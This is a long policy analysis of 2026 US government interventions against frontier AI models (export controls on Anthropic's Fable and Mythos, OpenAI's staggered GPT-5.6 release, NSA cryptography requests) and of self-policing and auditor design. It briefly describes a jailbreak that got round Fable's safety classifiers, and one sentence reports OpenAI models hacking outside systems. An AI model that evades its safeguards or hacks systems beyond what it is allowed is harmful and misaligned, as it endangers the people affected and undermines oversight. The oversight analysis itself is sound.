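Congress has not passed any of the licensing bills, so American officials who wanted to hold back a model in 2026 had to use an older law or ask the developer to do it voluntarily. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to shut down two Anthropic models. Two weeks later OpenAI restricted its next model at the White House's request. By early December the NSA had asked both companies to pause some of their research on breaking encryption, and they appear to have complied only partly.

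### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners, for finding and repairing flaws in important software through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was for the public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests and answers.

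Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards, and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about another subject, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models within 90 minutes. Anthropic argued that other models on the market could do the same things. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived shortly after 5 p.m., and by 10 p.m. the company had taken both models offline.

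Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and cited laws meant to keep civilian technology from an adversary's military intelligence services, but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

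A ban on foreign users shut out Americans too. US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, known as a deemed export, so the ban covered a Canadian using Fable in Chicago and a Canadian on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone.

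The threatened penalties were much heavier than the fines in California's or New York's laws. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison, which shareholders cannot serve on a manager's behalf. Obeying was also expensive. If the withdrawn model brought in 5 per cent of revenue at the firm in the earlier examples, 18 days offline would cost about $167 million, and the government would not have to prove that the firm had broken any rule.

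### What officials knew

Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, Britain's AISI and others had spent thousands of hours before launch trying to defeat Fable's safeguards. The company also says that the government explicitly approved the release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). If so, officials reversed that decision within three days.

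They did so after an outsider, Amazon, warned of a problem. Amazon was well placed to judge it, and its chief executive could reach a cabinet member the same day. An independent researcher with the same finding probably could not have reached one that quickly.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, denied in July that Jassy's call was the basis for the order. He told a House committee that the department had evaluated the risk itself and that its AI testing office did such assessments (S&P Global, 2026). Lutnick sent the letter a day after the call, so any evaluation of the jailbreak must have been quick.

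Some officials had been worried for longer. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to an earlier version of Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecoms company, of ties to China. The White House told Axios that it had threatened Anthropic with export controls over such a case. A source close to Anthropic replied that it had cut off the customer without needing a threat.

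The earlier quarrel may explain why the order covered Mythos 5. An official who no longer trusted Anthropic's choice of partners would have had a reason to take the model away from them. A jailbreak in the public version did not justify doing so, because these partners already had permission to use Mythos with fewer safeguards. Lutnick's letter gave neither explanation, so this remains a guess.

The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to act. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak or pull the model, according to *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* in Tom's Hardware. IAPP reports that a senior official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours". The source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue.

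In Feaver's terms, disputing a finding before the overseer decides is legitimate advice, while ignoring the decision is shirking. A 90-minute deadline makes the two hard to tell apart, because a company that argues for an hour has used most of its time to comply. Once Lutnick issued a clear order, Anthropic obeyed within five hours.

### Whether the order was proportionate

Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow. It essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws, and it turned up a few minor, known ones. The company suspects that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, and argued that the government's standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if applied to everyone.

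Anthropic later tested the claim that other models could do the same. In one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce it, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test.

In response, an administration official told Axios that Mythos was more capable than any other available model, Fortune (2026) reports. A gap in the safeguards of the most capable model could matter more than the same gap in another model, because the next person to exploit it might get something worse. To support this argument, officials needed evidence that the jailbreak could unlock something worse, and they have not published any.

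The order also hurt the government. NSA staff who test systems by attacking them lost access to Mythos, because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing, according to an official's account in Defense One (2026).

An official can reasonably suspend a model on weaker evidence than would justify blocking it permanently. In the earlier example, blocking a safe model cost $1 billion and releasing a dangerous one did $10 billion of damage, so the official should block a model once the chance that it is dangerous reaches about 9 per cent. Suppose a two-week suspension costs only $100 million and gives the company enough time to prevent the damage. The threshold for suspension is then 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 10), or about 1 per cent.

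This is a good argument for emergency powers, but it depends on the suspension being short. Lutnick's order applied "until further notice". An expiry date would have required the department to produce better evidence or let the order lapse.

### How the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by 14 June, but two days later the talks had stalled. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex to the letter, of which there were around 100, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Foreign employees of Anthropic and of those organisations could use it too. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". He withdrew the controls on both models on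 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often, and those requests then go to an older model. Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's testers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, withholding the models for 18 days improved safety only slightly.

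The government gained more from Anthropic's promises about its future conduct. Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to work with officials on "protocols and standards and releases for Mythos, Fable, and future models" and to report malicious activity (quoted in The Indian Express, 2026). He reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic failed "to adhere to its commitments", according to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026).

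Anthropic also promised officials early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for joint research. It was already doing some of this voluntarily. Trump's order of 2 June had ruled out mandatory licences, but the arrangement is no longer purely voluntary, because Anthropic can lose its licence-free status by breaking a promise.

### OpenAI's staggered release

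On 24 June, with Fable still offline, Altman told OpenAI's staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a short list of partners and that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, had requested the restriction. Stan describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

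OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly when the preview began on 26 June. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) refers to trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Officials who receive a list of customers do not necessarily have a veto over it. In July a White House official denied that the government approves or rejects releases, and said companies still decide when and how widely to release their models, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. But Lutnick had publicly described working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports.

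This time no jailbreak had been reported, and officials made the request as a precaution against what GPT-5.6 might turn out to be able to do. They knew about the model because OpenAI had shown them its capabilities and launch plans. By OpenAI's account, it found bugs in Chromium and Firefox but did not produce a complete working attack by itself, which kept it below the company's "critical" threshold for cyber risk.

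No law required OpenAI to agree. The company said it was complying because this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", which suggests it expected to wait longer if it refused. In the earlier example, holding a model back for 14 days costs a firm $130 million. If refusing might provoke a 90-day order that would cost $830 million, the firm does better to comply when it thinks the chance of such an order is above about 16 per cent. Before 12 June a developer might reasonably have put that chance near zero. After the order against Anthropic, it looks higher than 16 per cent.

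Fear of an order was probably not the only reason OpenAI deferred the public release of GPT-5.6. Altman wrote that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea", but that he disliked "the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. His view of how strict to be was close to the administration's, but he disagreed strongly about who should decide. OpenAI complied with the request for a few weeks while stating publicly that such a process should not become the long-term default. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 was later released to the public, and one version became the default for free ChatGPT users.

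Lutnick's order seems to have influenced other developers, much as Truman's dismissal of MacArthur influenced officers whom Truman never had to dismiss. When asked in July how the government could make the next company come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

In August, officials told executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading developers that the government would review new models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The reviews were to check that nobody could use the models to make biological weapons, or to break into classified systems or the networks that control nuclear weapons. These reviews went well beyond the June executive order, whose threshold covered only hacking.

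### The request to pause cryptography research

Encryption keeps payments, messages and state secrets private with mathematical problems that are too hard to solve in any reasonable time. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were progressing on these problems much faster than expected. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Private talks with the administration had been going on since the summer.

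In early December, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research, according to AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* adds that the NSA wanted any such work to go through small teams that coordinate closely with the agency.

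This request covered research, which outsiders cannot see, so it was much harder to enforce than a delay to GPT-5.6's release. The NSA knew about the discoveries because the companies had reported them, so punishing the companies could have discouraged later reports.

It is also unclear what officials could threaten. Export law could probably keep foreign staff away from the work, as it briefly kept them away from Mythos, but it gives the government no obvious power to stop American citizens from doing mathematics in California.

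In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography, and said these posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and decided not to publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models, including those used internally, from helping to develop new attacks. But they announced no pause, and argued that "slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries". AFP said this appeared to confirm that the two companies were still running tests. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had paused.

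The companies yielded to the NSA on secrecy, where both sides wanted much the same thing. Neither side gains if someone steals the findings, and the companies gave up little beyond some scientific credit by keeping them secret. Stopping the research would have hurt them much more, because they use it to learn what a model can do before they release it.

The case for a pause rests largely on the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work and use it to break encryption. If, for example, a foreign government needs 18 months to find a weakness by itself but could steal the result within six, preventing the theft gives banks and governments up to 12 more months to replace their encryption. But for weaknesses the companies have already found, guarding the results matters more than stopping work. A pause helps mainly by preventing further discoveries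 or by keeping staff from turning a theoretical weakness into a usable attack.

The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it could benefit from a weakness that nobody else knows about. Its conduct in December suggests that it put protection first, at least in public. It warned organisations to change their encryption sooner than even the companies expected, according to VandeHei. The White House promoted the joint statement on social media, so the administration was at least publicly content with partial compliance.

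### Law, fear and agreement

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | Cryptography research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Binding order | Request | Request |
| What officials knew | Amazon's report and the results of earlier tests | What OpenAI had shown them | What the companies had told them |
| Threat | Prison, fines, loss of the market | An order like Anthropic's | Unclear |
| What the companies conceded | Full withdrawal, then commitments on future models | A few weeks' delay and a restricted list of customers | Secrecy and tighter access, with no announced pause |
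| Likely main reason | Law | Fear of an order, with some agreement | Agreement |

Companies' reasons for complying affect how long they comply. A company that agrees with a request will probably keep its findings secure even after officials stop paying attention, while one that complies out of fear has reason to reconsider whenever the threat weakens, for instance after a court ruling or a change of government. OpenAI and Anthropic responded differently to requests from the same administration, probably more because of how easily officials could check on them than because of the companies' characters.

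Three cases within six months under one president give little support for any broader conclusion, and they may not be typical. VandeHei reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" without publicity, and describes the NSA's role as "like a secret regulatory regime". He does not name the models or say how officials did this. If he is right, the public record leaves out the cases in which companies gave in quietly.

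### Reasons and courts

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular activity. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department often uses such letters to stop chip companies from selling to specific Chinese buyers. Applying one to every foreign national in the world was unprecedented. Kessler confirmed that the departments of State, Defense and Energy, which review ordinary licence applications, did not have to approve the letter.

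Keeping the jailbreak secret until Anthropic had fixed it was defensible, but that does not explain why the department could not describe the danger in general terms or say how serious a jailbreak must be before it steps in. Other developers needed to know this to avoid similar orders. By the end of June, Anthropic had started working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale for rating jailbreaks, based partly on how much an attacker gains and how easily others could find the same jailbreak. The scale would help, but the companies would be writing it, and the government has not set a standard of its own.

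Shortly before the order, White House officials told the Commerce Department's testing office to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. A published assessment might have settled the argument for outsiders. The most detailed public account of Fable's safeguards is therefore Anthropic's.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground", because Congress did not design the export laws for models that people use over the internet. Some courts have also treated published computer code as protected speech. Members of Congress raised similar doubts within a week in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

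A company would still find it hard to test these arguments in time. The 2018 act exempts export control decisions from the general statute under which companies usually challenge federal agencies. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or plainly exceeds the department's powers, but these cases are harder to win. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic obtained an injunction 17 days after it sued. At the same speed, a company that sued on 12 June would have obtained one on 29 June, one day before Lutnick lifted the order.

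A court has even less to review when the government makes a request. A company could cite the Supreme Court's decision in *Vullo* to argue that officials had disguised a threat as a request. It would have to show that there was a threat and that releasing a model counts as speech, and it would be suing the officials whose goodwill it needs for its next release. Such a suit would have been a much greater burden on OpenAI than Altman's public complaint was.

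### Models that nobody can recall

Lutnick's order worked within hours because Fable and Mythos ran on computers that Anthropic or its cloud providers controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the order would have achieved very little, because people around the world would already have had copies. US export rules also generally exempt freely available technology and software, so the department would have had trouble restricting even the copies still in America.

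Officials have even less influence over foreign developers. Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the finding that led to the order, and its maker, Moonshot, has published the weights of other models in the same series. Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a non-profit, told Thomas and colleagues that there was "still a question mark" over how the administration would treat equally dangerous Chinese models with weaker safeguards. An order against an American company can give defenders time only while its model is ahead of its Chinese rivals.

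The same is true of the cryptography findings, which are even easier to copy. A leading model's weights can take up a terabyte or more, but a mathematical method may fit on a few pages, and a researcher can leave with it memorized. The companies' secrecy may delay other governments, but even a long delay may not be enough to protect information sent with the old encryption. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they can, according to WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*. Changing the encryption now does not protect messages they have already stored.

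## Self-policing and auditors paid by the company

The NSA could ask Anthropic and OpenAI to guard their cryptography findings, but the companies' own staff had to guard them and judge whether they had done enough. Governments often leave a firm to check its own precautions because it already has the experts and the records. Self-policing has been the Trump administration's main public answer to worries about frontier AI safety since September 2026.

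### The competence–control trade-off

A government that relies on private experts wants them to be both capable and obedient. Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, argue that it cannot have as much of both as it would like. Close control slows experts down and takes away some of the independence that made them useful, but without close control they may neglect what the state needs or sell it to a rival.

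Johansen and Kruck describe four ways a state can respond, and expect its choice to depend on how fast the technology is changing and how intense the rivalry with other powers is. Fast change gives private firms a lead officials cannot match, so officials hold back. Intense rivalry makes officials unwilling to let firms set the priorities. When both pressures are strong, the state still needs the firms but no longer trusts them to act alone, so it turns to binding rules. The last column of the table gives the period in which Johansen and Kruck found each response in American policy on autonomous weapons.

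| Technological change | Rivalry | Predicted response | What the state does | US period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Moderate | Collaborative capacity-building | Pools its resources with private experts | 1990s |
| Strong | Moderate | Soft regulation | Endorses voluntary codes without enforcing them | 2000s to mid-2010s |
| Moderate | Strong | Centralised capacity-building | Builds its own expertise so that it can do without the firms | Mid to late 2010s |
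| Strong | Strong | Hard regulation | Sets binding rules, monitors firms and punishes violations | Early 2020s |

In the 1990s the United States spent about 13 times as much on defence as China, and AI research was only slowly recovering from a slump. The Pentagon's research agency worked with universities and companies. AI patents nearly tripled in the following decade, and officials let the industry write its own principles. By 2015 American defence spending was only 3.7 times China's. The Pentagon tried to build its own AI capacity but could not compete with private employers for talent. AI patents rose 62.7 per cent from 2021 to 2022, while fear of China kept growing. The US government banned exports of advanced AI chips to China and tightened the rules for drones the military buys.

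Four periods in one country are a small test of a theory with four possible outcomes, and the classification of one period is doubtful. Johansen and Kruck classify the mid to late 2010s as a time of moderate technological change, partly because the computing power used in training grew at its usual pace. They contrast this with the early 2020s, when they say it doubled every 3.4 months. But OpenAI published the same doubling time in 2018, for models trained since 2012. If change was already strong in the 2010s, the theory predicts hard regulation for those years, which is not what the Pentagon did.

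Both pressures are strong in 2026, so the theory predicts hard regulation. The June export order against Anthropic and the Pentagon's ban on Claude fit this prediction. The September accord does not, because it is a voluntary code that the state endorses but does not enforce, which is almost exactly Johansen and Kruck's definition of soft regulation. Their theory is about military innovation, not the release of commercial models, so this mismatch doesn't refute it. Perhaps officials compel companies where they see a threat to national security and leave other decisions to them. But the president's views may also matter more than the theory allows. Johansen and Kruck rejected explanations based on party politics because earlier shifts did not follow elections, but Trump's dislike of AI regulation is a good reason to reconsider them.

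Whatever the reason for it, the accord resembles Huntington's objective control, but without a profession like the officer corps to uphold the standards.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the text, which sets out four layers of checks:

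1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company acts on them.

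The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The same day, Trump vowed not to "stifle" the technology (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start".

The National Law Review points out that the accord has no penalties, no supervising agency and no government certification. It also doesn't define an independent auditor, set a method for the audits or require publication of the results. The fine in the deterrence condition used earlier is therefore zero. The only remaining deterrent is the business a company would lose if a violation became public, and an unpublished audit does little to expose violations.

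The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by that date, according to White House wording quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

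The companies' promise to hire auditors by a certain date is an improvement because anyone can verify it. But they set no date for finishing an audit, so a company that signs a contract on December 31 meets the deadline even if the auditor has not started work. The auditors are also due a month before the minimum standards, which each company will write for itself. An auditor can report that a company has met its standards without being able to judge whether those standards are adequate.

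### Anthropic's three tiers of evaluator

Anthropic had already gone further than the accord required. In October it gave six people from METR, the non-profit that had examined OpenAI's internal monitoring over the summer, laptops, desks and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Their access is broadly comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors. As Amodei had promised, METR may publish without Anthropic's approval. The company can ask it to remove only narrow kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model design, and METR can tell the public when it thinks a removal was unjustified.

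METR is the only evaluator on these terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators. Those in the middle tier see less but can still publish freely. Those in the lowest tier, including the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

The company compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators station permanent examiners inside the largest banks. But those examiners work for the regulator, and a bank cannot dismiss them. The blogger thezvi also doubts, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that evaluators at any company get the full access of an employee, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide.

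According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and not depend on it financially or operationally. An auditor whose income comes from developers' fees has trouble meeting that condition. The prospect of repeat business, which gave military contractors a reason to do careful work for the government, gives an auditor a reason to please the company it audits.

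### The auditors of Gujarat

The best test of whether this conflict of interest matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since the 1990s, the most polluting plants there have had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor.

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment on 473 of these plants with the regulator's help, and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They left about half of the plants under the old system. For the others, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at some of the plants soon after the auditor's visit, a step known as a back-check. In the second year, auditors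 whose readings matched the back-checks earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but back-checks found that 59 per cent did. Even if every plant that the auditors failed was over the limit, more than half of the plants that passed (at least 52 of every 93) were too.

Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant falsely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so incompetence cannot explain the earlier figures. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. In 2015 Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment for its own audit scheme.

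Because the researchers changed several things together, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors and how much from the back-checks. Evidence from another industry suggests the payer matters. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), a study of nearly 17,000 factory audits by Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill, found that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit. The audits differed in other ways too, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment.

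| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, experiment | White House accord | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Chance | The company | The company |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | Not specified, presumably the company | METR has said in the past that it takes no fees from AI companies for evaluations |
| Who repeats the measurements | Almost nobody | Independent engineers, for a sample | Nobody | Nobody |
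| Who sees the result | The regulator | The regulator | The board committee | The public, with limited redactions |

The accord comes closest to Gujarat's old system, but the accord's auditors can report only to the company's directors, whereas the reports in Gujarat went to a regulator. That regulator could order a plant to close or have its water and electricity cut off, so plants had a reason to clean up once the auditors became honest.

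Smoke is also easier to measure than a model's dangers. Two engineers with the same equipment should get similar readings from one chimney, but two teams testing the same model may get quite different results because one wrote better prompts. Back-checks would still be possible for some tests. For example, the Commerce Department's testers could repeat a sample of an auditor's hacking tests and publish how often the auditor had missed something.

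Assigning auditors at random would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, which had many audit firms. Very few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and some of them already work closely with particular developers. A central fund looks simpler. Each developer could pay into it in proportion to its spending on AI, and a government body could choose the auditors, so no auditor would lose income by annoying a developer.

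### Regulatory markets and vigilant incentives

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would go further and have private firms do most of the regulating. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023) they propose that the government set target outcomes, such as a maximum rate of some kind of accident, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of checking, and could pay salaries that a government department cannot. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers resemble this design, though the Commerce Secretary would keep the power to stop a model.

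Companies that can choose their regulator may choose a lenient one. To address this, Hadfield and Clark propose that the government monitor the private regulators and suspend the licence of any that misses its targets. This works for frequent accidents, but much less well for a catastrophe that has never happened, because careless and careful regulators would have the same clean record until one occurred.

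Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han modelled how the government should pay such regulators in *Both eyes open* (2023). The obvious method, a bounty for each violation that a regulator catches, can discourage thorough checking. In an invented example, thorough checking costs a regulator $3 million more than superficial checking, and the bounty is $10 million. Companies soon learn which regulators are thorough, and cut corners only when theirs is not. A thorough regulator therefore has no violations to catch and collects no bounties. A superficial regulator misses its clients' violations, so it collects none either, but it spends $3 million less. Regulators stop checking thoroughly, and the companies go back to cutting corners.

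The three researchers recommend what they call vigilant incentives, in which the government pays every regulator unless it discovers that the regulator missed a violation it should have caught. With the same $10 million reward, a thorough regulator keeps $7 million after its costs. A superficial regulator's clients cut corners, and if the government discovers half of these cases, the regulator earns $5 million on average, so thorough checking pays better.

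Their simulations followed populations of companies and regulators in which the less successful tended to copy the more successful. They found it "alarmingly easy" to choose incentives that fail, and bounties were the main example. Vigilant incentives could keep thorough regulators in business and companies behaving well if the reward covered the cost of checking.

The simulations depend on assumptions about how companies learn, and nobody has tried the scheme on AI developers. The example also shows that the government must still do some of the work itself. If the government discovered only one missed violation in five, a superficial regulator would expect $8 million, more than a thorough one. With these figures, thoroughness pays better only if the government discovers more than 30 per cent of missed violations, and for that it needs competent testers of its own.

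### The nuclear industry's peer inspectors

Self-policing has worked reasonably well in at least one dangerous industry, nuclear power. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, a presidential commission urged the industry to set and police its own standards. The utilities that ran the reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years and grade it from 1 to 5. INPO shares the grades with the chief executives of the other utilities but not with the public.

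Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), explains why executives who hated outside interference put up with this. Another serious accident at any plant might have closed them all, so each company had a strong interest in how well the others ran their reactors. A bad grade embarrassed executives in front of their peers, and it could also cost their company money because the industry's mutual insurer took the grades into account.

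Embarrassment did not always make companies improve. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner's directors a damning letter, and the company's top executives left soon afterwards. Rees concludes that INPO's influence depended on having a regulator behind it that could close a plant. INPO's inspectors, like the government's, also failed to spot the corrosion at Davis-Besse.

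American reactors had far fewer emergency shutdowns by the 1990s than in 1980, but the commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so the decline cannot all be credited to INPO.

AI developers, like nuclear utilities, are partly exposed to each other's failures, because a disaster caused by one company's model would probably lead to severe laws for all of them. But most American utilities in the 1980s were regional monopolies, which lost nothing by showing another utility's engineers how they ran a reactor. Anthropic and OpenAI compete for the same customers, and either would learn a lot that is commercially valuable by inspecting the other. Unlike the utilities, AI developers also have no mutual insurer and no regulator that can take away their licence to operate. An industry inspectorate could protect trade secrets by hiring permanent staff and barring them from joining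 a developer for some years after they leave, but it could not give itself the power to shut a developer down.

### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

In June 2026 Amodei proposed modelling AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. The FAA must approve an airliner before it can carry passengers, and AI regulators have no such power. The FAA also delegates much of the checking to the manufacturers' own employees. In 2019 its acting head told senators that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion.

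Boeing selected and managed the engineers who approved parts of its designs on the FAA's behalf. Its 737 MAX had software called MCAS, which pushed the plane's nose down if a single sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful late in development, and FAA staff who needed to know this did not fully understand the change. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

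The House transportation committee's report on the crashes (2020) cites a 2016 survey of the Boeing employees who did this work for the FAA. Of those who replied, 39 per cent had perceived undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA relied on these engineers' judgement, but Boeing decided their pay and promotion and had a delivery schedule to meet.

Delegation was only part of the failure. The FAA itself decided how much training pilots would need, and two Boeing test pilots misled it about MCAS. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including compensation for airlines and victims' families, to settle a criminal charge over this deception. The power to approve a product does little good if the official using it has been misinformed. In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA a say over which company employees may act for it and banned manufacturers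 from interfering with them.

The internal safety teams that AI developers promised to form by 31 December will be in much the same position as Boeing's engineers, except that they won't even have a formal duty to a regulator. An overseer who wanted to rely on these teams could apply the 2020 reform to them. Officials would approve the teams' members and hear from them directly, and the company could not dismiss members without explaining why.

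### How developers have kept their promises

In 2023, before the accord, the leading developers made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, on matters such as outside testing and protecting model weights from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average was 53 per cent, and OpenAI had the highest score, 83 per cent. On protecting model weights the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. These scores measure openness better than conduct, because a company may guard its weights well and say little about it. But outsiders have little reason to be confident that a company is keeping a promise they cannot check.

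Companies also rewrite promises that become inconvenient. The Future of Life Institute found that four leading developers had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, including Anthropic, which had built its reputation on caution. *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* (Atlas Daily, 2026) reports that the company now promises to delay a dangerous model only while it believes it has a significant lead. That is rational for a company that thinks a less careful competitor would otherwise take its place, but it means the promise lapses when the race is closest, which is when an overseer would most want the company to keep it.

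Still, developers sometimes hold back. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September after its own researchers raised concerns. Basu notes that *The New York Times* reported the next day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A summer of very bad press may explain why the company listened in September.

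Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, offers a more hopeful theory of why companies behave well, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When a responsible practice draws a recruit to Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always then become "much more interested" in the practice. This is plausible, since good researchers are scarce and can choose their employer. But the evidence is one chief executive's account of his own company's influence. As thezvi points out, candidates who want a job at Anthropic also have a reason to praise whatever it is known for. Amodei accepts that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

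### The six-week delay

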